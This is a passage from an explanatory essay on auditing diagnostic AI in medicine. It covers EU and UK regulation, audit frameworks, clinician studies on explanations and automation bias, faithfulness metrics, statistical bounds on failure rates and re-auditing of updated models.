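The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies to diagnostic software. A related regulation covers laboratory tests, including most software that analyses pathology slides. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence and show that the software gives reliable, repeatable results. For most diagnostic software, an independent organisation called a notified body checks this evidence. Neither regulation specifically requires manufacturers to explain a model's individual outputs.

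The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need a notified body's approval. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of uses that includes emergency patient triage. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly.

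Article 13 of the Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the intended purpose, the level of accuracy and known risks. Where relevant, they must also describe performance for particular groups and provide information that helps explain the output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and avoid trusting it too readily. A developer might offer a heat map to meet these duties, but Article 13 does not set a test of whether the heat map accurately reflects how the model produced its output.

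Of the Act's provisions, the rules on assessment come closest to requiring internal evidence. A notified body can ask for access to the trained model, including its weights, if this is necessary and other reasonable ways of checking the system have proved insufficient. It could then run probes and ablations, although the Act does not require it to.

The UK regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which contain no separate duty to explain an AI model. In 2024, the UK regulator, the MHRA, published non-binding transparency principles with the FDA and Health Canada. They recommend telling users about a device's intended use, development and performance, and about its logic when that information is available. This qualification allows for cases where developers don't know how their model reaches its answers.

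### Frameworks for medical audits

Good practice goes further than these rules. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2022) describes an audit that developers and hospitals can carry out together. The auditors begin with the model's intended use and its place in patient care. They then list the ways it could fail and judge how likely each failure is, how much harm it would cause and how easily someone would notice it. This technique, called failure modes and effects analysis, comes from engineering.

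The auditors next collect documents, data and the model. They look for patterns in the model's errors, compare its performance across subgroups, and give it difficult or altered inputs to see what makes it fail. Finally, they decide how to reduce the risks they have found. All of this is possible with query access, so a hospital could do much of it without seeing a product's weights.

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system for the detection of proximal femoral fractures*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a model that detects hip fractures. The model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for radiologists, but it made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease. At another hospital, the AUC stayed high, but the threshold chosen earlier gave a different balance between missed fractures and false alarms. A hospital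 that looked only at average results could have missed both problems.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir and colleagues, 2025), a set of 30 recommendations that 117 experts agreed on, calls for developers to first establish with users whether an explanation is needed and what it is for, and then to evaluate it. This is sensible because an explanation that helps a developer find a shortcut the model has learned may be of no use to a doctor treating a single patient.

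*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking which kinds of evidence a decision rule uses before anyone applies it. The paper's software, AnFiSA, sorts through genetic variants and labels each piece of evidence by its purpose, field of knowledge, biological scale and method of collection. If a rule is declared to use evidence about a single variant but uses a measurement of the whole gene, the software rejects the rule.

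A demonstration of the software used an existing protocol that picks out 55 of 5.6 million variants for closer study. The software applies the protocol's rules in order, and the first one that fits decides the outcome, so it can show exactly why it kept or rejected a variant. In a shortened example, the first 13 rules did not apply to one variant, and the fourteenth selected it because of its pattern of inheritance.

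AnFiSA's approach fully accounts for explicit rules, but not for a neural network that supplies one of their inputs. Suppose a rule refers patients whose slides get a tumour probability above 0.9 from a pathology model. The approach could check whether the rule is allowed to use an image-based score, but it could not show whether the score depends on a tissue fold. Bouzinier and colleagues also write that EU and FDA rules require systems to show how they reached a decision. That overstates the FDA's position, since its guidance is not binding and mostly concerns disclosure and performance.

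### Do explanations help clinicians notice a wrong model?

A less thorough audit might be enough if doctors could reliably spot a faulty model from its explanations. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether they can in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study in *JAMA*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. Each assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

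In some cases, participants also saw predictions from either a standard AI model or a deliberately biased one. The biased model might, for example, diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the predictions alone or with heat maps of the chest X-ray, which were meant to show what had influenced the model.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. That interval is consistent with heat maps undoing over half of the loss or making it slightly worse. The study is still good evidence that a hospital should not rely on heat maps to protect patients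 from a biased model.

In *Care to Explain?* (*Radiology*, 2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was explained either by marking the relevant part of the image or by showing similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with marked images and 85.3% with similar cases. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. Marking the image apparently made physicians more willing to accept good advice, without helping them reject bad advice. Every physician saw some explanation, so the study did not measure how they would have done without one.

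Written advice can mislead doctors in the same way. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT for six cases. For half of the physicians, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who saw unaltered recommendations. All the physicians had taken a course on using AI, which evidently did not protect them. The trial measures the harm from bad advice but not the effect of the explanations, because no group saw the wrong diagnoses without the accompanying text.

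These studies used written cases or isolated images. Doctors may be more careful with real patients, but they may also be busier. The specialists who reviewed the evidence Cedar cited mostly repeated Cedar's mistakes, which is consistent with the studies. Somebody needs to look for a model's systematic faults before doctors use it, with more time and more cases than a doctor has at the bedside.

### Is clinical validation enough?

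Some researchers conclude that hospitals should put their effort into clinical validation. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that reliable evidence of its benefit was what mattered. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explainability methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision. They recommend thorough testing on varied groups of patients instead.

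Their argument is strong for explanations shown to doctors at the bedside, and the later trials support it. A faithful explanation is also weak evidence that patients benefit. Even if an audit showed that a detector relied entirely on the shape of tumour cells, the detector could still miss one cancer in five.

But the comparison with aspirin has limits, because a tablet contains the same drug in every hospital, whereas a model's inputs change whenever a laboratory buys a new scanner or changes its stain. A validation study directly covers only the conditions in which researchers ran it. To judge whether its results will hold elsewhere, a hospital needs some idea of what the model relies on. If a detector relies on tissue folds, for example, its accuracy may depend on how carefully technicians prepare the slides.

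Validation can also miss a shortcut that works at every hospital in the study, and it has little power to detect failures in small groups of patients. An internal audit can suggest which cases to collect. If the audit shows that a fold feature strongly affects the output, researchers can look for tumours with folds instead of waiting for enough to turn up in a random sample.

Ghassemi and colleagues accept using explanations to find faults and audit systems, which narrows the disagreement. A hospital should require clinical validation whatever the result of an internal audit. It should use the audit mainly to find faults that the hospital can then confirm on real cases.

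### Setting up the test

An audit needs a stated intended use, because the same error can matter much more in one setting than in another. Suppose a hospital wants a Virchow2-based detector for cancer in lymph nodes. If the detector only decides which slides a pathologist reads first, a missed tumour delays the diagnosis. But if it clears slides that no pathologist will read, the patient may go untreated. According to Mondaq, the FDA's discussion paper would similarly rate risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be.

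The statement should also name the users, the tissue types, the scanners and the point in the diagnosis when people see the result. The FDA draft recommends describing most of these in a submission, so a hospital can reasonably ask the vendor for them.

The auditors also need access to the version that the hospital will use, including the encoder, the classifier on top of it, the software that prepares the slides and the threshold for calling a slide positive. An audit of Virchow2 alone would not show which of its features the detector uses. An audit of the detector at a threshold of 0.5 may also be misleading if the hospital sets the threshold at 0.2, because an edit that lowers a slide's probability from 0.3 to 0.1 changes the result only at 0.2. If the vendor will not share embeddings or activations, an independent auditor could run the tests on the vendor's computers.

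Before they see the test results, the auditors should then write down a hypothesis that those results could disprove, such as "Setting the five tissue-fold features to zero will change the diagnosis on no more than 1% of slides that have folds." This hypothesis specifies the features, the edit, the slides and the result that would count against the model. "We will look for shortcuts" is too vague because no result could disprove it.

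This matters because testing a large dictionary can produce many false positives. If auditors tested all 40,960 features in PICASSO's dictionary at the usual 5% level, they would expect about 2,000 significant results even if none of the features had any effect. They can still explore freely on one set of slides, as long as they test what they find on slides from other patients.

The plan should also include controls that separate real findings from artefacts, such as removing random features of similar strength and comparing the results with a simple baseline.

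### Choosing a measure of faithfulness

If the audit covers explanations, the plan has to say how it will measure their faithfulness. Different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove for three common ones. Two of them are versions of the measures in the Cedar study:

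sufficiency = p(full case) − p(only the cited findings)

comprehensiveness = p(full case) − p(everything except the cited findings)

where p is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Here, unlike in the Cedar study, a low sufficiency score is good. A high comprehensiveness score is good, as before.

Suppose that a model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 if a case mentions both fever and cough, or both low oxygen and an abnormal X-ray. Otherwise it gives 0.2. A patient has all four findings, and two explanations each cite two of them:

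| Cited findings | p with only these | p without these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever and low oxygen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The first explanation scores better on sufficiency because it names both findings in one pair, which are enough for the model to reach the diagnosis. The second scores better on comprehensiveness because it names one finding from each pair, and without those two findings the model cannot reach the diagnosis from either pair. Both scores are correct because the measures test different properties of a model that can reach the same diagnosis in two ways.

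The third measure, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each finding a number. It adds up the numbers for the findings that the auditor removes, compares the total with the actual fall in probability, and averages the squared difference. Removing findings together instead of one at a time can reverse how infidelity ranks two explanations of the same model. Here, one explanation might give all four findings 0 and another might give each 0.175. If the auditor removes one finding at a time, the probability never changes, so the first explanation has an error of 0 and the second has an error of 0.175², or about 0.03. If the auditor removes all four together, the probability falls by 0.7, so the first explanation has an error of 0.49 and the second has an error of 0.

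Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle these choices, so people have to justify them by what the explanation claims and what it is for. Their main example is the notice in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. The notice's legal purpose supports some ways of choosing those reasons but leaves others unresolved.

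No comparable rule determines which measure to use for a diagnosis, so the hospital or regulator that will rely on the result should choose it. A vendor that chooses after seeing the scores can pick the most flattering one. Comprehensiveness is more useful for finding out whether a detector depends on a suspected shortcut, provided the auditor also removes other cues that could substitute for it. If doctors will use the cited findings to check a diagnosis, sufficiency matters more, because the findings should at least support the model's answer.

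The framework Shanklin and colleagues propose covers changes to a model's input, not to its activations. But an auditor who ablates features faces similar choices, such as whether to set a feature to zero or to its average value.

### How many patients?

A test with no failures does not show that failures are impossible. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

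upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent cases, none of which failed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the detector has no failures in 300 cases, the hospital can be fairly confident that it fails in no more than about 1% of similar cases. But if only 30 of those patients had a rare type of cancer, the failure rate for that group could be almost 10%. To get the same 1% limit for the rare cancer, the hospital would need to test about 300 patients who have it, again with no failures.

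A single failure among 300 cases would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The cases must be ones in which the failure could happen. If the failure is a missed cancer and 5% of the 300 patients have cancer, only 15 cases are relevant, and the limit is 18% even if the model misses none. The cases must also be independent. Three hundred tiles from ten patients are much closer to ten cases than to 300, because tiles from one patient share the same tumour, stain and scanner.

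Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so when an audit tests ten separate subgroups, the chance that at least one limit is too low can reach 40%. The auditor can correct for this by using a 99.5% limit for each group, but for a group of 30 the limit then rises from 9.5% to about 16%.

Three hundred patients from one hospital give a useful limit for that hospital, but they can't show how results vary between laboratories. An audit should therefore report each site separately and include the one where the model will be used. Few hospitals have 300 cases of every rare cancer, so several may have to pool their results. If even that is impossible, the hospital should state the wide limit or exclude patients with that cancer from the intended use.

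### Reviewing the findings and acting on them

Experts have to judge whether a feature that affects the output is medically reasonable. Metzger and colleagues recommend that reviewers first practise together using written criteria, and that the audit state how well the reviewers agree. A senior expert should settle only the cases that remain unclear. Metzger and colleagues also suggest involving several institutions to share the work and bring in doctors who see different patients.

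Simple agreement can look better than it is. Suppose that two pathologists each call 90% of features medically reasonable. They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of features even if they judged at random. If they actually agree on 85%, their agreement beyond chance is

(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 17%

of the possible amount. This measure is called Cohen's kappa, and a value of 0.17 would be a poor basis for approving a model.

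The audit plan should also link each possible finding to an action, because people can easily explain away an awkward result once they have bought the product. If removing the fold features changes too many diagnoses, the hospital might reject the model, send all slides with folds to a pathologist, or ask the developer to suppress the features. Each action needs its own test. For instance, sending folded slides to a pathologist works only if the software can recognise folds, and the software may save little time if a fifth of slides have them.

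An updated model needs a new audit, because findings about one set of weights may not hold for the next. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a developer can include a plan for some updates in its original application and, once the agency has authorised the plan, make them without a new submission. A hospital could ask for that plan to include an audit of each new version, using the same hypotheses and limits.

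The update may also come from another company. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring of a generative device may have to cover its underlying foundation model. A device maker that uses an outside model over the internet might not know when it has changed, so the contract should require notice of changes and a fixed version number. A new scanner or staining method can also change the results while the weights stay the same, so at least the tests on outputs should be rerun.

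Repeating everything could be expensive. Metzger and colleagues estimate that the computing for one sparse autoencoder for a large language model costs $1,000 to $4,000, and that trying several settings can cost over $10,000. The first range seems low for the largest jobs, since their figures of 3,000 GPU-hours at up to $4 an hour give a total of up to $12,000. Expert review would add to the cost.

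Auditors can save work by rerunning the fixed tests first. For a new version of the lymph node detector, they could measure accuracy on the stored test slides, check how well the old dictionary reconstructs the new embeddings, and then repeat the fold ablation. Poor results would show that they need a new dictionary. Even if the results are good, the update may have added a shortcut that the old dictionary cannot represent, so a major update should get a new search for features even if it passes. The stored slides become less useful if developers use them to tune later versions, so the hospital should keep some that no developer has seen.
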